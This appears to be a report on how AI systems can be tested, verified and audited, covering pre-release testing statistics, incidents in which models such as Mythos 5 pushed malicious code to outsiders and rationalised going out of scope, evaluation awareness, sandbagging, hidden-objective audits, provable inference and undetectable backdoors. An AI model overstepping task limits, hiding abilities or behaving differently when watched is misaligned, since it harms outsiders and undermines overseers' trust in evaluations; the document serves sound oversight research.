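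In early 2026 a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the new code correct for every possible input, as de Moura reported in the talk *Lean* (2026). The proof covers only the Lean version, so the original C code that other programs use could still have bugs. In April the messaging service Signal and two partners announced a project to verify both Signal's protocol and the code that implements it, according to a second talk by de Moura, also called *Lean* (2026). According to Lean's website, Amazon proves security properties of a Lean model of Cedar, its language for deciding who may access what, and then uses ordinary testing, not proof, to check whether the production code behaves like the model.

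People can describe exactly what each of these programs should do, but a description can still leave out a requirement. An obvious specification for a compression program is that unpacking a packed file must return the original. A program that merely copies the file meets this specification but saves no space.

### No complete specification for an appeal

Parts of a benefit appeal do have exact specifications. A program can check whether the claimant filed on time, whether the weekly amount follows from past wages, whether a cited statute was in force and whether a quoted sentence appears in the transcript. If a draft failed any of these checks, the agency could reject it before a referee saw it. The checks would catch some of the faults Nevada found in testing, such as citations of the wrong law.

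Appeals are usually about disputed facts or how a loosely defined word applies to them. Suppose the law denies benefits to people dismissed for misconduct, and an employer dismissed a woman for arriving late five times. She says that her bus route had changed and that she had warned her supervisor, who denies it. To put "misconduct" into Lean, someone would have to decide in advance how many late arrivals count, which excuses matter and how much a warning helps. Legislators often leave such words open so that officials and courts can deal with cases nobody foresaw. A requirement to treat like cases alike has the same difficulty, because someone must first define which cases are alike. If the developer writes those definitions, it also takes over part of the agency's power to set conditions.

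Debate doesn't need a formal definition because the referee supplies the standard, but the result then depends on the referee's judgment and attention. Lean could prove that the woman is ineligible if she gave no warning and if five late arrivals without warning amount to misconduct, but it couldn't establish whether she warned her supervisor.

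## What tests can and cannot establish about a model

Nobody can write a complete specification for judging an appeal, let alone for everything else people ask a general-purpose model to do. Developers therefore run a model many times and infer from the results how it will behave later. This inference requires enough runs to catch rare failures, and runs that resemble real use.

### Testing before release

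Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 devotes more than 300 pages to tests of the model that Anthropic released under those two names in June. Some are capability tests, which measure what a model can do when it tries, such as finding ways to attack software. A high score establishes that the model has an ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks one, since the testers may have given it poor tools or it may have held back. Someone must also judge what the scores mean. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 could help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, and said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

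Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do. In an automated audit, a second AI model plays the user, invents the results of the tested model's actions, and steers that model towards situations where it might lie or cause damage. Testers can also read the model's chain of thought for signs of why it acted as it did. Interpretability researchers examine the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. They look for patterns that accompany a concept, such as "this is a test", and can suppress a pattern to see whether the behaviour changes. Such work indicated that Mythos 5 recognised some of its reckless actions as transgressions while carrying them out.

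Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8, and that the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing something its developer doesn't intend) was low. Within seven weeks, testers at Britain's AISI found the model trying to insert malicious code into a stranger's open-source project. In September, after studying the break-ins that occurred during its own tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audit had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

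Anthropic ran a 24-hour round of alignment tests on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, before letting its staff use it as an agent. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of that model's system card, the tests missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only once staff were using the model under monitoring. Longer testing might have revealed it.

### What no failures in 10,000 runs can establish

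Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, and testers run it n times on independent tasks representative of real use. The probability that they see no failures is (1−p)ⁿ. With p = 0.0003 and n = 10,000, this is about 5%, and a higher p would make it smaller. Testers who see no failures in 10,000 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. More generally, the limit is about 3/n.

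At a billion uses a day, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't establish that. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, testers would need three billion clean runs, equal to three days of use.

By the same arithmetic, if the benefits agency tests the drafting tool on 300 old appeals and finds no unlawful refusals, the rate could still be 1%, or ten a month.

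Long tasks make large samples hard to collect. The runs in which Claude broke into outside systems lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and AISI's July exercise consisted of 122 runs across seven models. Even if all 122 runs had tested a single model and shown no failures, its true failure rate could still have been 2.5%.

### Runs that are alike, and situations that nobody tried

A test often produces fewer independent results than runs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a later AISI evaluation in which Claude Opus 5.5 went through 100 simulated scenarios three times each and never attempted the attack AISI was looking for. If the 300 runs were independent, the upper limit on the rate of attempts would be 1%. But if the three runs of a scenario always end the same way, AISI has only 100 independent results, and the limit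 is 3%.

For the cases in between, statisticians divide the number of runs by 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the results of runs of the same scenario agree. With m at 3 and ρ at 0.5, the 300 runs count as 150 independent runs, and the limit is 2%.

Runs can influence one another. During the July exercise, one agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, later agents found and used what it had left.

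A larger sample doesn't help if the tests leave out the situations that cause trouble. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. AISI did, partly by accident, because some of its instructions wrongly prohibited the intended route. In seven of ten such runs, Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route anyway, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The faulty instructions don't fully explain the model's behavior, since it also overstepped in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

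Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond its scope in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, 13 independent runs of the same exercise would have had a 95% chance of exposing the problem, while millions of ordinary conversations might never have exposed it. The rate is also a poor guide to the model's behavior in ordinary conversations, which take place with the usual safeguards on.

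### Flaws planted for examiners to find

Researchers can test a model's examiners in the same way as an agency's referees, by planting a flaw for them to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring system in its training rewarded, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then looked for anything concerning without knowing what had been planted. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden aim. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions as an API customer can, did not find it.

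The contrast suggests that access matters a great deal, but four teams are a small sample. By the same reasoning, three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. All four teams also examined the same flawed model, so the experiment couldn't measure how often examiners wrongly flag a sound one.

Serious hidden flaws may be rare, in which case most of a test's alarms could be false. For example, a method might catch 75% of flawed models and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones. If 20 of 400 models are flawed, it will flag 15 of them and 38 sound ones, so only 28% of its alarms will be right. A developer who has seen many false alarms may start to ignore the method's alarms.

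Later experiments replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an investigation many times. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues gave an agent the flawed model from the first experiment. The agent identified the hidden aim in 13% of its investigations, and in 42% when another agent pooled findings from many investigations. *AuditBench* (2026) widened the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. Tools that worked well on their own often failed to help the agent, which did best with tools that only send the model varied questions. This seems to conflict with the first experiment, in which the team without inside access failed. The results may differ because the human teams with more access could also search the training data, or because agents make poor use of tools for examining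 a network's internals.

How researchers plant a flaw also affects how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench*, flaws trained in through invented documents were easier to find than flaws trained in through examples of the behaviour. Success at finding planted flaws therefore doesn't guarantee equal success with flaws that arise by themselves in training, as Mythos 5's did.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) examines whether testers can detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. One team prepared five models, some honest and some that underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell which were which. Questioning the models failed because a sandbagging model can convincingly imitate a weaker one. Brief extra training with a single correct example of the task consistently brought out the hidden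 ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. Such training is therefore useful for learning what a model can do, but an improvement is weak evidence that the model was hiding something.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a representative set of tasks can mislead if the model can tell that they are tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. It did so most often in the scenarios most relevant to loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown.

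The latest figures on evaluation awareness come from the system card for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator uses interpretability tools to look for signs that the model internally treats the situation as a test, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the signs connect to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 29% for Mythos Preview comes from a different measure, so the five figures don't form a single trend.

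As cheema points out, the card barely estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This effect matters more than the percentage, because a model that recognises every test but behaves the same regardless would be no harder to assess than one that recognises none. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

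A model's suspicions about a test can skew the result in either direction. If the model thinks someone is testing its conduct, it may behave better than usual, and the test will understate the risk. If it thinks the people and systems it can reach are simulated, it may attack more freely, and the test may overstate the risk. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's simulated runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which was true. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore don't know how it would have behaved on the real internet, although the attacks it attempted were outside its instructions in either case.

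### Why newer models attack less

On 23 October 2026, Anthropic and AISI published separate assessments of Mythos 5's behaviour in the July exercise, after sharing transcripts and discussing their findings. AISI used 100 scenarios to test whether the behaviour was a one-off. Each scenario gave a model a hacking exercise with a specified target and a record of failed attempts. AISI counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as the maintainer of an open-source project.

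| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
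| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Of the two zeros at the bottom, GPT-5.5's deserves less trust. The model held back mostly because it predicted that the attack would fail, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go ahead. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs the model reached the limit on how much text it can process.

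Both organisations found that Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attack much less. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed. Anthropic's September assessment of the earlier incidents gave evidence for this. Biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, had become less common across Anthropic's released models, and adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it on a separate test that the exercises didn't include. But Anthropic found no single root cause and suggests only that the added exercises may account for some of the improvement.

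AISI is unwilling to credit training for the newer models' better behaviour, because these models are also much better at recognising when their conduct is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of its runs, but when AISI asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time. The newer Anthropic models gave that answer much more often. They may have learned to respect the limits of a task or to recognise when someone is checking.

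Both explanations can be true, and the evidence so far doesn't establish how much each contributes. Anthropic's own simulation of one of the earlier incidents is a reason for caution about the size of the improvement. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs of that simulation, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. In AISI's scenarios, the rate for the same two newer models was 1% or less. Two careful tests of similar behaviour gave results that differ by a factor of 30 or more, so neither figure can be treated as the models' general rate of misconduct.

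Three further experiments would help to separate the explanations:

1. Run the newer models through AISI's scenarios while suppressing the internal patterns that accompany awareness of a test. Anthropic has already tried suppressing these patterns in Mythos 5. If attacks stay rare, training deserves more of the credit, though suppression may disturb other parts of the model's thinking.
2. Train two copies of one model, identical except for the added alignment exercises, and measure both how often each attacks and how often each recognises a test. Only a developer can do this, and AISI says it lacks the necessary information about training.
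3. Make the scenarios harder to recognise. AISI has built a simulation of a coding agent at work inside an AI company, in which models consider much less often that they are being tested. If attacks become more common as recognition falls, AISI's suspicion is right.

The choice matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on a newer model, because an improvement that depends on the model recognising tests could disappear in the unusual, unmonitored situations where it is needed most.

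### What written reasoning is worth

Much of this evidence comes from the models' own chains of thought. Järviniemi and colleagues say they couldn't have understood the July incident without them, but their experiments also give reasons to distrust chains of thought. They took the record of Mythos 5's run up to just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four statements added, the model usually agreed, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in all 25 simulated continuations. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25, though with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

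The model often defended itself by claiming that the target was simulated. When asked directly, it pointed in 90% of its answers to a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the target's project, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% of its answers, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its environment was artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. An honest but careless reasoner would presumably have made some mistakes in the other direction.

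Anthropic found a similar bias in its own Mythos 5 incident. When it showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. In July, Anthropic relied on the model's statements that it was in a simulation. It now says those statements alone did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. Its interpretability work provides only weak evidence that the statements differed from the model's internal state.

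It is hard to tell what a model considered when it wrote nothing about it, too. When models attacked in AISI's replication of the incident, they wrote about possible harm in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. In the remaining runs, they may not have considered harm, or may have considered it without writing it down. Mythos 5's written reasoning also takes more effort to follow than that of earlier models because it contains more jargon.

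One transcript is only one sample of what a model might do. In one run, an internal Anthropic research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real, but when Anthropic restarted the run from earlier points, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns.

Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of a problem than of its absence. If a model writes that it is disguising harmful code and then does so, the text and the action support each other. If it writes that nobody will get hurt, testers need to change the facts it relies on and see whether its behaviour changes too. The benefits agency could run the same test on a drafting tool. Suppose the tool drafts a refusal of a woman's claim and gives as the reason that she never warned her supervisor about arriving late. The agency can add a message from her giving that warning to a copy of the file and run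 the tool again. If the tool still refuses the claim but gives a new reason, the first reason probably didn't decide the case.

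## Cryptographic and hardware checks on which model is running

However thoroughly the benefits agency tests a drafting tool, the results won't apply to next month's drafts if the supplier has switched to another model by then. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a supplier could save money unnoticed. The supplier could send requests to a smaller model at busy times, store the weights with fewer digits ("quantization"), skip some of the model's layers, or reuse the model's answer to a similar question.

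Some resellers probably substitute a different model for the one they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't offer it. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers and tested 24 model offerings from three of them. Eleven failed a test of which model was answering, and three more gave suspicious results. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. A failed test doesn't prove substitution, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, but some of the 187 papers may describe a model that the researchers never used. These findings don't implicate the developers.

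### Judging by the answers

Asking a model for its name is unreliable, because the provider can instruct it to give another one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of its quantized version. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance, although similar classifiers can tell unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy. Exam scores didn't help either. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test in its original form and 77.8% when quantized.

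A dishonest provider can also hide substitution by doing it only some of the time. One statistical test that compares answers did no better than chance when a fifth of the answers came from the quantized model. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes ranking the API's answer among answers from a trusted copy of the model. If the API runs the same model, its answer should be equally likely to land at any rank. Cai and colleagues got the strongest results from the probabilities a model assigns to each token, which differ even between a model and its quantized version. Both methods require a copy of the genuine model, which customers of Claude or GPT-6 don't have.

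### A fingerprint of the weights

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, typically 256 bits long. Changing a single weight produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same number. If a developer publishes the hash of a model's weights, an outside evaluator who receives the weights can confirm which model it tested. The developer can't later pass off different weights as the ones it hashed.

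But a customer who receives only text can't compute the hash, and the developer could publish the hash of one model while serving another. The customer needs evidence that the model with the published hash produced the answer. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that participants considered this problem technically tractable and a solution commercially useful. A solution would let a customer check whether outsiders' test results still apply to the version now running.

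### Attestation by secure hardware

An attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design that uses attestation to protect model weights and customers' data:

1. As a server starts, a security chip computes a hash at each stage and combines the results.
2. The chip signs the combined hash.
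3. A separate key server compares the hash with that of the approved software.
4. If they match, the key server releases the key that decrypts the weights.

A server with altered software doesn't get the key, so it can't run the model. Whoever controls the key server therefore decides which software may run, and Anthropic is exploring arrangements in which other parties run key servers. If a regulator ran one, it could withhold the key from an untested version. It could then stop a model by technical as well as legal means, at least on servers that depend on its key.

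Attestation slows a model only modestly. In tests by Cai and colleagues with a small Llama model, a protected chip produced 15% fewer tokens per second when handling one request at a time and 3% fewer when handling 64 at once. Customers can already use attestation, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, but Nvidia's guarantee for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

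The customer has to trust the chip's maker and whoever has physical access to the machine. In the design above, Anthropic relies on its cloud suppliers for physical security because not every AI chip fully supports this kind of protection yet. The hash also gives little assurance unless someone outside the company has examined the software it identifies, because a chip can correctly attest to a program that sends half its requests to a cheaper model elsewhere.

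### Re-running a sample of answers

Someone who has the weights can repeat the calculation and compare the results, but cannot expect an exact match. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several providers and to their own copies of two small models, with all deliberate randomness switched off, no provider's answers exactly matched those from the copies. Computers round numbers at every step, and different chips and programs round in a different order. The resulting small differences can change a word and then everything after it.

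*TOPLOC* avoids this problem by recording short fingerprints of the model's intermediate results, designed to tolerate small rounding differences. Another provider can check them with a fraction of the original computation. In the paper's experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. *DiFR* (2025) offers two checks. One uses only the answer text and needs batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens to detect a misconfigured model reliably. The other also uses intermediate results and can detect some subtle changes from a single token.

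Song objects that such methods require the checker to have the weights, the full prompt, and sometimes the random numbers used to choose each word. The customer of a closed model has none of these. An agency that rents an open-weight model could have another supplier re-run a sample, but an agency that uses Claude would need the developer to give an evaluator access.

### Anthropic's FlashProve

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a model with a published fingerprint produced a given answer to a given request. In the interactive proofs described earlier, a customer catches a cheating provider by asking unpredictable questions. In these newer systems, a hash of everything the provider has written so far selects the questions instead, so the whole proof is a single file that anyone can check.

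Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The provider first publishes a "commitment", a fingerprint used in later proofs. This step takes about 39 minutes per model and covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). After answering a request, the provider generates a proof and sends it to the customer, who checks it against the commitment.

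The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. On a single H100 chip, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second, but only when it proves 24 requests together. At that rate, 1,000 tokens would take nine seconds. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives a rate of 17 tokens a second for a request proved alone, or about a minute for the longest request FlashProve can handle. The proof for such a request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds.

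Generating a proof takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as producing the answer. That is a large improvement, since as recently as February 2026 *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) put the best zero-knowledge methods at thousands of times the computation of an ordinary answer. Proving every reply would still take far too much chip time.

A customer could instead demand proofs for a random sample of answers after receiving them. Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 10% of its replies, and customers demand proofs for 50 replies chosen at random. The chance that all 50 came from the promised model is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The 50 proofs take as much chip time as 3,600 to 4,700 ordinary replies. That would add less than 0.5% to the chip time of a service that gives a million replies, but it is several times the chip time needed for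 the benefits agency's 1,000 monthly drafts. Small customers could share the checks, though a provider that cheated only one of them might then escape notice.

FlashProve can't yet prove the agency's drafts, because it handles at most 1,024 tokens per request and a hearing transcript is much longer. It also assumes that nobody can break its hash functions and that the running software matches the mathematical design. The team proved the design's main guarantees in Lean and wrote a slow checking program in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. According to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so someone must still compare them by hand.

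Song also points out that FlashProve and similar systems prove the calculations of a version of the model that uses whole numbers, whereas companies normally serve models that use rounded decimals. The two versions can give different answers on long texts or when two possible next words are almost equally likely. The provider would have to serve the whole-number version or accept that it can't prove some answers its model really produced.

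*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) explains that the checker accepts an answer if some set of weights matches the commitment and produces that answer. A provider can commit to a poor model and still prove all its answers, so an evaluator must test the model behind the commitment, and every customer must receive the same commitment.

### How the methods compare

Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, proves answers from the model in the form companies normally serve. The provider commits to the weights, the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing words, then proves a random selection of small steps in the computation. By default, a provider can cheat on just under half of the computation and still pass. One that cheats on more than half has a probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁵ of passing 105 checks. If it prepares as many as 2⁶⁴ proofs and sends only the luckiest, that probability rises but stays below 2⁻⁴¹,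 which is less than one in a trillion. Lowering the tolerance from half to a fifth triples the work of proving.

Other researchers give up some secrecy or work with smaller models. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to its intermediate results, then reveals the results along a path through the network and the weights involved. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses proofs about long sums to cover every token of an answer.

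| Method | What the customer must trust | Cost | What it reveals | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation, measured by Cai and colleagues | The chip maker, the data centre and the approved software | 3% to 15% fewer tokens per second | The software's hash | Available now |
| *TOPLOC* and *DiFR* | A checker who has the model | For TOPLOC, a fraction of the original computation | Weights and prompts, to the checker | Research tools |
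| Anchuri and colleagues | That checking a path exposes cheating | 5.8 milliseconds to commit, 12 to check | Some weights and intermediate results | Research prototype |
| Gailly and colleagues | The cryptography and the code | 86 to 174 tokens proved per minute | The answer, but not the weights | Tested on GPT-2 and Gemma 3 |
| FlashProve | The cryptography and the code | 72 to 94 times the chip time of the answer | The answer, but not the weights | Open-source prototype, tested on 400 billion weights |
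| FlashProve-Next | The cryptography and the code, with a tolerance for cheating | 450 seconds per proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights | The answer and the model's rough dimensions; secrecy of the fastest version not yet proved | One researcher's prototype |

The speeds in the table come from different models and machines, so they can't be used to rank the systems. DeepProve, for example, reaches 174 tokens a minute on GPT-2 in its developers' tests. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tested the same proof system on the smallest GPT-2 with 16-token texts, and each text took about 104 seconds to prove, or nine tokens a minute. The short texts explain part of the difference, since proving 32 tokens took only 1.8 times as long as proving 4.

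Commercial claims can be harder to assess. The company Attestable reports proving 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights. According to noze, by 12 August Attestable had not released anything that would let outsiders repeat the test or said which proof system it uses.

### Older and newer cryptography

A large quantum computer could break the most widely used signature methods, which rely on factoring large numbers or on elliptic curves. Security chips mostly use these methods to sign their attestations, so an attacker who broke them could forge a statement that a server was running approved software. The weaknesses announced in December 2026 make replacing these methods more urgent, but replacement may be slow where the signing keys are built into the chips.

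*NanoZK* (2026) also uses elliptic curves for its zero-knowledge proofs. Its checks take about 22 milliseconds for a 12-layer model, but someone with a quantum computer could in principle forge the proofs. FlashProve relies on hash functions, which Anthropic expects to resist quantum computers. FlashProve-Next and the system by Anchuri and colleagues also build their commitments from hashes. Statistical tests and plain re-running don't depend on cryptography for their conclusions.

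### Checking how a model was trained

A fingerprint identifies the finished weights but doesn't show what data or computing power went into them. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). AI chips would occasionally store a hash of the weights they were working on, and the developer would keep a record of its data, settings and intermediate versions. Inspectors could then pick some chips, ask the developer to account for the stored hashes, and re-run short stretches of training to see whether one version leads to the next. They would also need to know who owns large numbers of chips, since a developer could otherwise train on machines it hadn't declared.

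Nobody has built this system at the scale of a frontier model, but researchers have built some of its components, including zero-knowledge proofs that could replace inspectors' access to the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested proofs of training on models with 125 million to 13 billion weights, and the proofs took 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token sample. At the slower rate, a single machine would need about 8,000 years to cover a trillion tokens, so inspectors would have to rely on samples here too.

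Proofs of answers might help enforce limits on training indirectly. If regulators could confirm that a developer's chips were busy answering customers, they would know that those chips weren't training a new model. Razzaq lists this among the uses Anthropic suggests for FlashProve. But Song notes that a proof in FlashProve-Next doesn't establish which chip did the work. Regulators would also need a reliable count of the chips and a way to detect unreported work on them. Several proposals therefore combine monitoring devices attached to the chips with protection for whistleblowers, though engineers haven't yet built or seriously tested many of the devices.

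### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even full access to the finished weights may not be enough to find a deliberate flaw. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden way to make the model approve any application after a tiny change, such as different final digits in the amount requested. The company could then sell those changes to applicants.

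They prove two results. The first applies to any model and uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks whether a few small details of each application form a valid signature on the rest. If they do, it gives whichever answer the company wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. A tester who can only submit applications would have to forge a signature to find even one on which the altered and original models differ, so the bank will almost certainly see nothing wrong, however many test cases it tries. Someone who reads the model's code might still notice the part that checks signatures.

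In the second result, the bank may examine everything, including the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used to start training. No efficient program can distinguish the tampered model from an honestly trained one unless it can solve problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. One version of the proof relies on lattice problems, which also underlie much of post-quantum cryptography, so a quantum computer isn't expected to help the bank.

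The second result rules out a general guarantee that inspectors with full access will find every backdoor. However, it covers only two simple kinds of model, those based on random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. It doesn't show that anyone can hide a backdoor equally well in a frontier language model, or that any company has tried.

A customer may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input, which can disrupt the precise change that triggers the backdoor. This requires a limit on the size of that change, and too much noise makes the model useless. The signature-based backdoor can survive further training by the customer. The second attack fails if the customer supplies the random numbers and the company proves that it followed the agreed training method. But the customer must then know how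 the model should be trained, and customers often hire the company for that expertise.

In 2025 Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan proved that a customer can remove some backdoors without having to detect them when the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern. Suppose the right answer f(x) is a weighted sum of the numbers in an application x. The customer picks a random application r, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. The weighted sum for x + r is f(x) + f(r), so the difference is f(x). The model never receives x itself, so a trigger hidden in x is very unlikely to work. Unemployment appeals don't follow a formula like this, so the method wouldn't protect the agency.

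Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more reassuring result about attackers who can only put mislabelled examples into the training data. If training can learn the secret trigger rule from those examples, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples can learn it the same way. The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger, which may be difficult. The result helps a developer worried about outsiders contaminating its data, but it doesn't protect customers from the developer, which controls the weights and the random numbers directly.

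If the bank's supplier planted a backdoor and then committed to the altered weights, FlashProve would produce a valid proof for every fraudulent approval, because the committed model did produce those approvals. Nor do these checks catch an honest developer's mistakes. An attestation or a proof could show the benefits agency that today's drafts come from the model it tested in January, but if that model misread the law then, it will still do so now.

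## What outside reviewers of AI companies have been able to conclude

A proof or an attestation can show which model wrote a draft, but not whether the company tests, safeguards and changes its models as it claims. Outside reviewers can check some of this if the company gives them access. METR has published such reviews since October 2025, most of them about Anthropic, and they give a fairly good idea of how much an outside reviewer can establish.

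### Why the whole company needs checking

A correct finding about one part of a developer can lead to a wrong conclusion about the rest, and Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this happens. The simplest is that reviewers examine the wrong model. A developer keeps many models at once, including research models, versions for particular customers, and in-house tools with wider permissions than the public product. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face the following month came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and pre-release product tests don't cover such models.

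The software around a model can also change after the audit, for example when the developer adds a tool or loosens a filter. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a model refuses a harmful request in one chat but completes pieces of it in several. A company that protects its public service well may still protect its weights badly, and thieves who copy the weights can run the model without the filters that the auditor tested. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

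Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. Gaps in the records of computing power could point to an undeclared training run. Knowing who approves a release, and under what pressure, helps an auditor decide how far to trust the company's documents.

Their proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harms such as emotional dependence on AI. It leaves out slower changes in society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. A developer could pass every audit while its customers lose the staff who could take over from its AI.

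### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much the reader must take on trust. Brundage and colleagues grade them on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and give rough guesses at the cost of each.

| Level | Access | What the auditor still assumes | What the audit can catch | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with one system through an API, its chain of thought and some internal documents | The company's statements are true | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | $300,000 to $600,000 |
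| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to the model's internals, records of decisions and computing, and interviews across the company | The sample is representative, and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Sloppiness, selective reporting, practice that departs from policy | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large undeclared training runs | Several million dollars a year |
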